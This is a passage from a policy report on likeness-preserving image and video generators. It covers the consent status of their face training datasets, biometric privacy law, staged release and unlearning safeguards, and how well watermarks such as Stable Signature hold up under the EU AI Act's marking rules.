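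Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, after investigations by the artist Adam Harvey and the *Financial Times*. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or one of two other collections, and found that withdrawal had not ended its use. Copies still circulated on file-sharing sites, and other researchers had already made cleaned-up versions under new names. Some licences also left it unclear what people could do with models trained on the pictures.

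WithAnyone's evaluation still involves one of those versions. The instructions for *MultiID-Bench* tell users to download a face-recognition model whose file name ends in "ms1mv2", the usual name for a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The team used this type of model to score likeness. Anyone who repeats the test therefore relies on photographs that Microsoft withdrew seven years ago, though they never need to download them.

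Peng and colleagues recommend sharing responsibility among the people who make a dataset, those who use it, and the conferences that publish the results. This seems sensible, because the maker loses control of the dataset once someone downloads it. Conference reviewers could ask whether a paper relies on a withdrawn dataset, either directly or through a model trained on it, and could often find the answer in the file names.

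### Other ways to obtain faces

Researchers still commonly collect pictures of celebrities without their consent. *HiFi-Portrait* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used 960,000 pictures of 34,000 people. About 21,000 of the people came from IMDb-Face, an existing collection of film and television faces. Another 5,000 were celebrities whom the team searched for by name, downloading about 100 pictures of each before filtering. The remaining 8,000 came from a high-resolution version of VGGFace2, one of the withdrawn collections. The paper warns that people could use the model for facial fraud and restricts the data to research. Its ethics section mainly discusses the risk of the model accidentally producing nudity, and does not mention consent from the people in the pictures.

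Some teams collect photographs of real faces but don't redistribute them. *MICo 150K*, for example, began with 144,000 photographs of 5,403 celebrities, among other sources. The team used a closed image model to combine pictures of people, clothes and objects into about 21,000 composites of two or three people. Software then compared the faces with those in the source pictures and rejected any composite that did not preserve them well enough. Withholding the originals therefore protects the photographers more than the celebrities, because the composites are meant to preserve the celebrities' likenesses.

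Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced a harder problem in *PairHuman* because their subjects were not famous. They collected over a million pictures from Baidu and kept about 100,000 portraits that each show two people, more than half of them wedding pictures. Before releasing the portraits, they replaced every face with a synthetic one and removed location data and source addresses. Sun and colleagues also replaced the faces in their portrait collections and then deleted the originals. They left out albums with children or pregnant people and forbade users from trying to recover anyone's identity.

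Replacing faces is a real improvement for a couple who never expected their wedding picture to leave the photographer's website. But their picture has still been collected, and someone might recognize them by the dress or the setting. Replacing faces is also technically difficult when the aim is to preserve a likeness. If the software gave the bride a different new face in each picture, a generator could not learn from them how one face changes from one picture to the next.

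A developer does not strictly need celebrities or names to train a likeness-preserving generator. *CanvasComposer* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Snap, trains its generator on sets of pictures that show the same group of people in different poses and lighting. Paid volunteers could provide such a set in an afternoon.

The best-known recent collection based on consent is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony published in 2025. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries and territories, who can withdraw their consent later. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 (2023) contains videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries.

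| Collection | People | Pictures | Treatment of the faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiID-2M | About 3,000 celebrities and many unidentified people | About 1 million references and 1.5 to 2 million group photos | Addresses and embeddings released, for academic use |
| HiFi-Portrait | 34,000 | 960,000 | Real faces, for research use |
| MICo-150K, celebrity part | 5,403 | 144,000 before filtering | Original photographs withheld |
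| PairHuman | About 200,000 faces, possibly with repeats | About 100,000 | Synthetic faces in the released version |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | Paid participants who can withdraw |

FHIBE has about two thirds as many people as MultiID-2M has celebrities, but it has only about five pictures of each person, while MultiID-2M has more than 300 of each celebrity. Recruiting enough people therefore seems easier than photographing each of them often enough, in enough places and over enough years. FHIBE is also mainly for testing AI systems for bias, and its terms don't permit developers to train a general face generator on it.

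If a developer paid 3,000 volunteers $100 each for a session that produced 100 pictures, the fees would be $300,000 for 300,000 pictures. Recruiting the volunteers and keeping records of their consent would add to that. A large company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not. Several universities could share one collection, which would spread the cost and make withdrawals of consent easier to handle. The pictures would still lack the years of ageing and changing hairstyles that a film star's press photographs record.

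### Fame, research and biometric law

The main argument for using celebrities' photos without their consent is that they have chosen a public life. An actor who attends a premiere expects photographers to take his picture and newspapers to print it, so another copy in a research collection reveals nothing new about him. Research also benefits others, and asking 3,000 agents for permission might make a small project impossible.

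The first part of this argument overlooks the difference between being seen and being measured. Someone who sees the actor's picture in a newspaper does not get a list of numbers that can be used to find him in other photographs. *An Ethical Highlighter* notes that dataset makers commonly assume that "public persons" give up their right to privacy. Fame is also a matter of degree, and a person with a few thousand followers may have enough pictures online to be useful for training but none of a film star's money, lawyers or influence.

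A general right to refuse also has problems. *WIPIP Panel 3* (2026), notes from a meeting of intellectual-property scholars, records Lisa Ramsey asking whether such a law should protect the ability to earn money from performing or a "right to stay out of database". A comment in the notes adds that the details of a person's life are facts, and that newspapers want to license their reporting without their subjects being able to stop them. People's lives also overlap, so a wife who tells her own story tells part of her husband's. Similarly, four people in a group photo might disagree about whether a developer can use it.

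Biometric privacy laws avoid some of these difficulties because they apply to measurements of the face rather than to someone's whole public image. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. Computing an embedding to decide which celebrity is in a group photo fits that description closely. The regulation prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public", which might apply to an actor's own selfie but is harder to apply to a photographer's picture of him. A third covers scientific research, if EU or national law provides for it and there are safeguards for the people concerned.

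The regulation may not apply to a team in China that has no dealings with Europe, but it would apply to a university in Paris that downloaded the embeddings. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping. The ban fits MultiID-2M poorly, because the team searched for particular names and wanted to train a generator.

Chinese law is more directly relevant to a collection made by Fudan University and StepFun. The Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent to process it. It also permits reasonable use of information that is already public, unless the person clearly refuses or the use would have a major effect on her rights. The Civil Code allows researchers to use a published portrait to the extent necessary. It is uncertain how these rules apply together to face embeddings,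 but the right to refuse belongs to the person shown, which is a good reason to accept removal requests from her as well as from the photograph's owner.

One of the strictest laws is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a private company to inform people and get a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. It makes no exception for celebrities. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law doesn't cover photographs themselves, but courts have allowed claims over scans that companies made from photographs. It also has limited reach outside Illinois. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft after it downloaded Diversity in Faces, an IBM collection based on Flickr pictures, and a federal judge ruled for Microsoft in 2022 because too little of the relevant conduct had taken place in Illinois.

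Together, these laws do not require consent from every celebrity, but they suggest that an academic licence is not enough. A research exception usually comes with conditions on how researchers protect the people in the data, whereas the *MultiID-Bench* terms make users solely responsible for complying with the law and their own institutions' review policies. A university can also defend its use of the exception more easily if it keeps embeddings on a secure computer than if it publishes them for anyone to download.

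### Why consent to training does not prevent impersonation

Xu and colleagues tested their model, WithAnyone, only on people who had not appeared in its training pictures. The model still produced recognizable new pictures of them, so it had learned from 3,000 celebrities which features tend to stay the same when any person smiles, turns her head or stands in different light. The team relies on this in its public demo, which accepts a photograph of anyone.

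Nearly all the subjects in the PairHuman dataset are Asian adults in their twenties and thirties, but Pan and colleagues report that their model also preserved the faces of an elderly pair and of two people with very different skin tones and features. Two pairs are far too few to show that the model works equally well for everyone, but they do show that a generator can preserve the face of someone outside the groups in its dataset.

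An actress who got all her pictures removed from MultiID-2M would gain some privacy but almost no protection from WithAnyone. The next version would still learn how faces vary from the other celebrities' pictures, and a user could supply one of her press photographs as a reference image. A user could do the same with a photograph of a schoolteacher who was never in the dataset. Training only on paid volunteers would solve the dataset's consent problem, but the resulting generator could still put the schoolteacher in a picture she never agreed to.

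Training data matters more when a model can produce someone's likeness from their name alone. *WIPIP Panel 3* mentions the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose heroine looks a lot like the actress Zendaya because its creator used Zendaya's name in the prompts. The WithAnyone team saw something similar in one test of OpenAI's image model, which added a television character who was in none of the reference images. Removing a celebrity's captioned pictures before training could make this kind of copying harder.

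Some researchers already treat the two kinds of consent separately. *AnyMS* (2025) combines several people or objects in one picture without additional training, so it needs no new face dataset, but it still says that the person concerned should authorize the generated images. Chen and colleagues use invented people in their benchmark, but they warn that their scoring software could help someone build a better generator for multi-person deepfakes. They release it as a diagnostic tool for research.

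Consent to a dataset is worth having even though it doesn't prevent fakes. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* argues that scientists who scrape nude pictures to train nudity detectors, often for protective purposes, perpetuate the abuse of the people shown when they share those pictures without consent. Press photographs of celebrities are much less intimate, and including them does correspondingly less harm. But in both cases, people have an interest in what researchers do with their pictures, whether or not anyone uses the finished model to generate new ones.

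## Can staged release and built-in safeguards limit misuse?

Consent to training does not prevent impersonation, so other safeguards are needed. Before publishing a model's weights, developers can widen access gradually and fix problems as they appear. They can also build limits into the model. Both approaches work best while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

### From a private model to open weights

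Solaiman (2023) argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that release is a matter of degree, and listed six options. One, staged release, means releasing a model in parts or widening access over a planned period. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. This table applies the other five options to likeness-preserving generators.

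| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See selected examples, if anything | Results of its own tests |
| Hosted | Enter requests on a website or app | What people ask for and what gets past the filters |
| Programming interface | Send requests in bulk and sometimes fine-tune the model | The same, and what people use customized versions for |
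| Downloadable | Run, study and change the model in private | Only what users choose to publish |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | Only what users choose to publish |

The third step is especially informative for these generators because most misuse of open image models involves fine-tuned versions. Developers cannot learn what fine-tuning would add from a website that only accepts prompts. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can see which faces and subjects people train on, and can still refuse a training request.

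Developers can also limit downloads to approved people. Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles, where the developer cannot monitor them, though the restriction does slow the spread. A staged release needs good security. Stability AI began one for Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model, but not copies on other people's computers. Meta took down the demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days after people warned publicly that it could generate disinformation.

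### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept the weights private. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual material out of the training data, asked outside testers to look for ways to misuse the model, blocked explicit words and celebrities' names in requests, and checked the generated images. Users had to verify an email address and say what they wanted the model for, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make fake nudes of particular people on a large scale.

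When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later, it did not report testing for intimate imagery, and users could turn off its filter for sexual pictures.

The contrast supports controlled access, but it cannot show which precaution mattered most, because OpenAI used them all at once. It also partly reflects what people could add to each model, since hobbyists could apply DreamBooth only to a model they could download.

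Closed access can also make abuse easier. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from how easily people can use it, which depends on computing costs, the interface and how well the model serves their needs. A closed model with a simple interface can reach millions of people, including those without a computer suitable for running open weights. The hosted stage of a release can therefore expose more people to casual abuse than the weights would, as Grok's image editor did, unless the developer has working filters from the first day.

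### What developers have done in practice

Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards against intimate imagery in developers' English-language reports on ten families of open video models, and wrote to every developer. Only the CogVideoX team replied. No developer reported staging a release, making a model unlearn sexual content or resist fine-tuning, or testing what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Two said they had filtered their training data, two said they had tested for sexual content, and five prohibited intimate imagery in their licences. Some developers may have done more without reporting it, or reported it in another language.

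This table compares what five of the developers reported with each family's share of sexual search results on Reddit. Each family's share of other results is in brackets.

| Model family | Filtered data | Tested for sexual content | Licence prohibits intimate imagery | Share on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | Yes, in one sentence | Not reported | No | 40.1% (15.8%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | 45.5% (24.0%) |
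| CogVideoX | Yes, by email | Yes, by email | No | 0.6% (7.9%) |
| Cosmos | Not reported | Yes | Yes | 0.1% (6.0%) |
| Mochi 1 | Not reported | Not reported | No | 0.2% (4.4%) |

Cosmos's apparent success may not be due to testing, because Nvidia designed it for robotics and similar uses, and it may never have appealed to people making pornography. It also accounted for similar shares of the sexual models (3.0%) and other models (3.7%) on Civitai. People rarely used Mochi 1 for sexual content either, though its developer reported no safeguards. These reports contain too little detail to show which safeguards worked.

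Makers of face adapters have moved just as quickly. Wang and colleagues published the InstantID paper on 15 January 2024 and released the weights, code and demo together a week later, so they could not learn from the demo before the weights were public. The code's licence permits commercial use, but the face-recognition models it relies on are licensed only for non-commercial research. Someone making a fake nude of a colleague would break that condition, but the developers would have no way of knowing.

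Xu and colleagues released WithAnyone's demo, weights and datasets in October 2025, the same month as the paper. They made release of the training code conditional on the project reaching 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The project had 560 about five months after it was set up. This condition is based on popularity and has nothing to do with safety. An abuser also doesn't need the training code, since the weights are enough to make pictures.

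Zeng, Yang and colleagues were more cautious with LPM 1.0, a model that turns a single photograph into live video of a person who talks, listens and reacts. According to The Decoder's *New AI model generates 45-minute lip-synced video from one photo*, they have no plans to release weights, code or a public demo until "adequate safeguards and responsible-use frameworks are firmly in place." Their paper, *LPM 1.0* (2026), nevertheless mentions access through a programming interface, under a licence that prohibits impersonation without consent, so it is unclear who can use the model. They used only synthetic faces in their demonstrations. The paper also describes filters that check photographs, sound and text before generation starts, and recommends that operators keep a record linking each video to the permission for the face in it.

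Withholding LPM has a limited effect because Zeng and colleagues built it on Wan, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They added about 3 billion parameters and trained the result on tens of millions of clips. Another team could also start from Wan, though it would need similar data.

Open systems can already do part of what LPM does. Navard and Lim (2026) built Loki, a program that transfers one person's expressions and head movements to a photograph of another, and compared it with five systems whose weights anyone can download. They trained Loki on 1.7 hours of video, while HunyuanPortrait, the strongest of the five at this task, was trained on over 2,500 hours. Loki followed expressions slightly better than HunyuanPortrait and head movements slightly worse, but it was the least faithful of the six to the face in the photograph. These programs do not match LPM's live conversation,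 but Loki suggests that imitating a withheld model is becoming easier.

In an older example from 2022, Google kept its image generator Imagen fully closed, but Stable Diffusion gave the public an alternative that same year. The personalization method DreamBooth worked on both, so Google's decision delayed public access to personalized fakes by months at most.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

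Some safeguards are much easier to undo than others once people can change a model.

Solaiman notes that enforcing a licence is slow and expensive, and that developers cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model. Licences have more effect on businesses than on individuals. *Krea 2 Identity Edit*, a hobbyist's likeness add-on for the image model Krea 2, has a licence requiring anyone who deploys the model to moderate content. Krea could enforce this requirement much more easily against a company with a public website than against someone working alone at home.

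Output filters check finished pictures and block those that appear sexual, but they are of little use outside a hosted service. They cannot detect whether the woman in a picture consented to it. A nudity filter would also let through a fake video of a prime minister recommending an investment.

Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because someone has to teach the model what the developer left out. People used Stable Diffusion 2.x less for sexual content after Stability AI filtered its data, but Alibaba's filtering did not stop Wan from becoming popular for that purpose. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always add the missing ability. Removing sexual pictures also does little against fraud or political impersonation. Navard and Lim's Loki, for example, animates faces even though it is built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the filtered models.

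Developers use unlearning to try to remove an ability from a finished model. In one common approach, they retrain the model to respond to a request for the unwanted subject as it would to a harmless request. This takes little computation compared with training a generator. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, which took between about six minutes and eight hours to remove a subject. With most methods, unusual requests or a little further training can bring back part of what the model had supposedly lost. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on image generators and less on video generators.

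Newer methods try to make a model resist relearning. Kamachee and colleagues cite GIFT, a 2025 method whose developers found that it withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content, while the model could still learn from harmless pictures. Chen and colleagues trained the LoRAs in their tests for only 500 steps, so 2,500 is a meaningful obstacle for a hobbyist. But steps are a rough measure of effort, because the number of pictures used in each step and the amount it changes the model can vary. The result also doesn't show that the protection would survive a longer or better-designed attempt.

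One capable person can also remove a safeguard for everyone else. If restoring a model's ability to make nudes costs $2,000 in computing time and 10,000 people download the modified version, the cost is 20 cents per user, and the users need no special skill. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to deter the most determined people, unless model-sharing sites remove the modified versions they upload.

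None of these methods can simply block likenesses of real people, because a model that could not learn new faces would be useless to a woman who wants a portrait of herself on a mountain. Developers can make it harder to combine her face with nudity, but they cannot make the model detect whether she is the person using it.

### Editing add-ons before people share them

LoRAShield protects people who share a LoRA of themselves, such as a fashion model who wants others to use her likeness in fashion pictures but not in pornography. Before the file goes public, she tells the model-sharing site which subjects to block, and the site edits the file without needing her photographs.

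In a simplified form, with W for the base model's matrix, D for the original add-on and D′ for the edited one, the software reduces this sum:

‖u(W + D′) − s(W + D)‖² + η × ‖D′ − D‖²

Here u is an unwanted word such as "nude" and s is a safe alternative. The first term makes the edited add-on respond to the unwanted word as the original would to the safe one. The second term penalizes other changes, and η sets the strength of that penalty. At each step, the software first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that worsens the first term, then corrects for that harder case. A language model also supplies synonyms and opposites so the protection covers more than one word.

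In the nudity tests, a detector scored pictures made with the original LoRAs between 0.28 and 0.74, and pictures made with the edited versions between 0.02 and 0.13. Scores stayed at 0.08 or below when Chen and colleagues combined one edited LoRA with each of five others. Editing took about 14 seconds per file, so a site could process all 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai in less than six days on a single machine.

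But the LoRAs in the nudity tests were for two art styles, 3D rendering and pixel art, not for particular people. For a LoRA of Donald Trump, the researchers measured only how closely pictures matched an unwanted subject. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, that score fell from 14.08 to 12.70, much less than the drop from 19.71 to 15.24 for the 3D style. The researchers did not test whether further training would undo the edit, arguing that such training would damage the LoRA's normal function. They accept that someone with enough computing power could make a new LoRA.

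LoRAShield also depends on a willing uploader and a trustworthy site. Most celebrities depicted by LoRAs on Civitai did not upload those LoRAs themselves, and an uploader who wanted sexual pictures would not ask for the edit. A site could apply it to every LoRA of a real person, but deleting the LoRAs made without permission would protect the people depicted better.

### Changing the photographs

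People can also try to protect themselves by altering their photographs with software before posting them. The software makes small, hard-to-see changes meant to give a generator a distorted version of the face. This appeals to people who cannot influence developers or websites.

This protection, like the noise that Fawkes adds to photographs to block face recognition, may stop working when the software it targets changes. An abuser can wait for a better generator and use it on saved copies of the photograph, which the person pictured cannot update.

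Few people can also control every picture of themselves. InstantID needs only one photograph, so a single unprotected picture from a school website or a friend's wedding album could be enough. Protection may do more against a LoRA if nearly all the available pictures carry it. A useful test would mix protected and ordinary photographs of the same volunteers, compress them as social networks do, and try several generators, including some released after the protection software.

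### Who can afford a staged release

A staged release needs servers, people to read reports of abuse, and time. A large company that already sells access to its models has all of these, but a university group or small developer may not.

Hosting may not be the main drawback of staged release for academics. Wang and colleagues thank Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope for free computing time for InstantID's demo, and WithAnyone's official demo also runs on Hugging Face. Sites that already provide the computers could also offer standard filters, abuse reporting and a way to suspend users. The remaining drawback would be the delay, during which a rival may publish first and other researchers cannot build on the work.

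The burden of staging could also depend on the model. If a student's adapter only slightly improves on several existing ones, months of staging would prevent little misuse, because abusers already have nearly the same tool. A team with the first open model to make convincing live video from one photograph has much more reason to wait. If the team lacks the resources to monitor a demo, it could give a few outside researchers supervised access instead, or ask a larger organisation to run the trial.

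### An adequate test before release

Developers usually test a model by sending it requests and checking the results. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this is not enough for open-weight models, because people will change them. An adequate test would include having skilled testers fine-tune the model to try to restore what the developer removed, and testing it with the LoRAs and adapters that people are likely to add.

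The testers would need to compare the new model with the best existing open model. They could give both the same computing budget, then measure how realistic the results are, how well they preserve a face, and how much skill the work takes. Faces of consenting adults or invented people would be enough for these tests. A safeguard that survives 2,500 steps is useful if the older model produces worse fakes after the same effort, but it adds little if people can already get equally good results from the older model with no effort.

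The developer should decide before the test what result would delay the release. For example, it might delay if a small team could restore the model's ability to generate realistic nudity within a week and the modified model was clearly better than anything already public. Outside testers should be free to publish their findings, but not instructions for repeating the attack. If the model is a major advance, the developer should then run a hosted trial, let some users fine-tune the model, and set a fixed date for reviewing the records.

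Such a test would still miss some uses, and the standard should differ by harm. Testing whether a model can be fine-tuned to produce nudity doesn't measure whether a fraudster could use it on a video call. Measuring that requires a separate trial in which volunteers try to tell a live fake from a real person they know.

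## Do watermarks work on openly released generators?

Filters and unlearning are meant to stop a model from making fakes, whereas marking helps people recognize them afterward. Anyone who runs an openly released generator at home controls both the software that adds the mark and the file that carries it, so marking works mainly on pictures by people who don't disable or remove the mark. That may still be a lot of people, since many users of an app or a downloaded model probably never look at how it works.

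### Three ways to mark a picture

Provenance metadata is a record stored in the picture's file, next to the pixels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the best-known standard. The generator's operator records how the picture was made and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so that any later change to the record breaks the signature. Anyone can check the signature without a secret key, using a free tool and a public list of trusted signers. But Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that metadata is easy to remove and that social networks often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. So although a valid signature is good evidence of where a picture came from, the lack of one shows almost nothing.

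A watermark added after generation slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that matching software can find, so it is useful only to people who have that software. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Google offered a detector for its mark, and that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used a public library that can add and read theirs. Meta did not share its detector, so other companies' moderators could not check for Meta's mark. On an open model, the main weakness is that adding the watermark is a separate step that users can skip, and in the original Stable Diffusion code a single line switched it on.

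A model trained to watermark its output draws the mark as part of every picture, so there is no separate watermarking step to skip. The developer has to keep the detector for this kind of watermark fairly private, because someone who has it can use it to erase the mark, or to add the mark to a genuine photograph so that real evidence looks fake. *CSGuard* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make such forgery harder. A developer could still share the detector with a few large platforms, or let the public submit pictures to a checking service.

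Companies that run closed services can also store a digital fingerprint of every picture they generate and look for matches later, which requires no watermark. Nobody has such a database for pictures that people make on their own computers.

### Stable Signature and its false alarms

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a watermark into a generator like Stable Diffusion. This requires changing only the decoder, the part that turns the compressed picture into pixels.

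The researchers, most of them at Meta, first trained two networks together. One hid a 48-bit string (zeros and ones) in ordinary pictures, and the other, the extractor, read it back. In between, software cropped and compressed the pictures so that the extractor learned to read the string despite such damage. The researchers then kept only the extractor and adjusted it so that on unmarked pictures each bit would come out as 0 or 1 equally often and independently of the others.

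Next they chose one fixed string, the signature, and fine-tuned the decoder to reduce this sum:

error in the extracted bits + λ × visible difference from the original decoder's picture

λ sets how much weight picture quality gets relative to the strength of the watermark. The fine-tuning used fewer than 500 pictures, took about a minute on one graphics card, and barely changed a standard measure of picture quality.

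To test a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. An unmarked picture matches by luck, as if someone had tossed 48 coins, so it scores 24 on average. With k bits and a threshold of τ matches, the chance of a false alarm is:

P(M ≥ τ) = [C(k, τ) + C(k, τ + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2ᵏ

Here M is the number of matches, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. For 48 bits and a threshold of 41, the fraction is 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656, which is 0.00000031, or about 3 in 10 million. The formula in *The Stable Signature* counts only scores above 41, which would give about 5 in 100 million, but the paper's test also flags pictures that score exactly 41.

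A site that receives a billion pictures a day would therefore wrongly flag about 310 of them. Fernandez and colleagues compare this with the best detector they knew of that didn't use watermarks, which would have wrongly flagged 10 million a day while catching half of the fakes. Detectors have improved a lot since, but few could be trusted at that scale.

False alarms add up when a site has to check for many developers' watermarks. If it checked for 100 different watermarks at the same detection threshold, it would flag about 31,000 genuine pictures a day. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the site would then miss more watermarked pictures.

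### How much damage the mark survives

Fernandez and colleagues measured detection at a stricter setting, one false alarm in a billion, which requires at least 44 of the 48 bits to match. They detected 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of pictures that were cropped to half, brightened and compressed. After those three edits, the extractor still read 92% of the bits correctly, but that is about 44 of 48, so an average picture was right at the threshold.

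The mark was weaker when the generator had redrawn only part of a picture. In one test, the redrawn area averaged 27% of the picture, and the rest kept its original pixels. The extractor read 89% of the bits correctly before the three edits and 78% after them. The second figure is about 37 matches, too few even for the lower threshold of 41. Many fakes of real people are also only partly redrawn. A "nudify" app keeps the woman's face and the room behind her, and the network that copied Canadian influencers redrew little more than their mouths.

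These figures measure how well the mark survives ordinary handling, not deliberate removal. Attackers with unrelated tools could remove it only by visibly damaging the picture, and attempts to retrain the marked decoder also left visible flaws. The mark was much easier to remove when the attacker had the generator's unmarked original. Fernandez and colleagues call this a strong assumption because the developer need never distribute the original. But people downloaded the unmarked originals of Stable Diffusion and Flux long ago. A developer who wants a lasting mark therefore has to build it in before the first release.

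All these results come from the method's inventors, who tested it in 2023 on one of Meta's own image generators. The results do not show how well the watermark would hold up in video, or against people using tools developed in the three years since.

### When the user has the model

A company that runs a closed generator adds the watermark on its own computers and sends the customer only the finished file. The customer can try to remove the watermark from that file, but the next picture they request will have it again. Someone with open weights can change the generator once and get unmarked pictures from then on. They can also share the altered version or use an older model that never had a watermark.

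Leaving the mark in place is easier than removing it, though, and the usual ways of customizing a model may not affect it. LoRAs of a person and adapters such as InstantID normally change the part of the generator that removes noise, not the decoder. If a developer released a base model with a decoder that watermarks its output, someone who added a LoRA of an actress would probably still produce marked pictures without knowing it. The many "nudify" apps that may run on lightly modified open models would probably produce marked pictures too, unless their makers removed the mark.

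The decoder is also the easiest part to replace. *AquaLoRA*, a 2024 method that *CSGuard* cites, addresses this by using a LoRA to merge the watermark into the noise-removing network of customized Stable Diffusion models. A user cannot discard that network and still have the model. But the method is meant to help makers of customized models recognize stolen copies. It therefore relies on the maker wanting the watermark, and someone who uploads a LoRA for making nudes of a colleague does not want one.

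A watermark for open weights has to survive changes to the model as well as to the picture. Cropping and compression tests don't measure whether it survives changes to the model. A better measure would be the number of fine-tuning steps the watermark withstands, both when someone trains the model on ordinary pictures of a new person and when someone trains it to remove the watermark. Developers could publish this number next to the detection rate.

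Open release also weakens a second use of *The Stable Signature*, tracing a picture to the user who generated it. The researchers tested this by giving each user a copy of the model with a different signature. They picked the right user out of 100,000 for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones, and never identified the wrong user. When everyone downloads the same file, a match identifies only the model. A developer could give each registered downloader a copy with its own signature, but users who pooled their copies were able to confuse the identification.

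### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators before the EU's marking rules applied. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one meant as an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation, inspected the metadata and ran the available detectors. In the table, a system counts as marking if the researchers found a hidden mark in at least some of its pictures. The right-hand column includes visible labels that users could switch off or pay to remove.

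| Type of system | Tested | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App uses another company's model and names it | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or demo on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App uses a model it does not name | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Only four systems (8%) added a visible label to every picture. Of the 19 with a hidden mark, 11 had only metadata or a C2PA record, and eight had an invisible watermark.

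Closed and open systems differ greatly in whether they mark their pictures. Stability AI marked pictures on its own website, but the researchers found no mark in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or XL on Hugging Face, so the released weights did not add the mark themselves. They also found none in pictures from FLUX.1-dev, though another Flux-based demo on Hugging Face added metadata. The Hugging Face demo of DreamO, a ByteDance project that can put the person in a photograph into a new picture, also left its pictures unmarked.

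The survey may have missed watermarks that companies keep secret, and ten systems are too few to give a reliable rate for Hugging Face. It also provides little evidence about likeness-preserving generators as a group. Their developers recommend watermarks, as Dahan and colleagues did when they released ID-LoRA, but a recommendation in a paper doesn't watermark the files that users produce. A survey of these projects would need to record separately whether the developers recommend a watermark in their paper and whether the released code adds one by default.

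Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to incentives. Customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI, and some app makers charged for removing their visible label as part of a paid plan. Companies that also run a search engine or social network have more reason to mark pictures, since they don't want unrecognized AI pictures in their own services or training data, but a small university team has neither concern. In the survey, though, most apps that named their model relied on a handful of developers, so a robust mark in a few base models could spread to many products.

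### Who has to mark by law

Two of the four transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concern generated content such as pictures. The provider of a generator must put a machine-readable mark on its output, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. A business or public body that uses a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market four more months to start marking their output, and Jarovsky reports that this period ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

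In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally asks providers for several layers of marking. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard. Combining metadata with a watermark makes sense because the watermark may survive when a social network strips the metadata.

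The duty to mark output applies to AI systems, meaning things people can use, such as a website or app. A model is one part of a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty covers open-source systems. Someone who publishes only a model or another component has no such duty, though the Commission encourages them to build marking in. Publishing only the weights of a face adapter would therefore not normally trigger the duty, but offering a public demo of the adapter would. A company that retrains an existing system and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and has to mark its output too.

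This puts the duty on app makers, who are often small, although base model developers are better placed to build in a strong mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues had suggested treating companies that offer a model through a programming interface as system providers. That would cover more developers, but still not those who only publish weights.

Private individuals are largely exempt from labelling deepfakes. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media. That person does not have to label it, but the provider of the tool still has to mark the file. Sites that only pass on other people's pictures have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. Responsibility is less clear when Hugging Face runs someone else's model behind its own interface, because the site is then doing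 more than passing on pictures.

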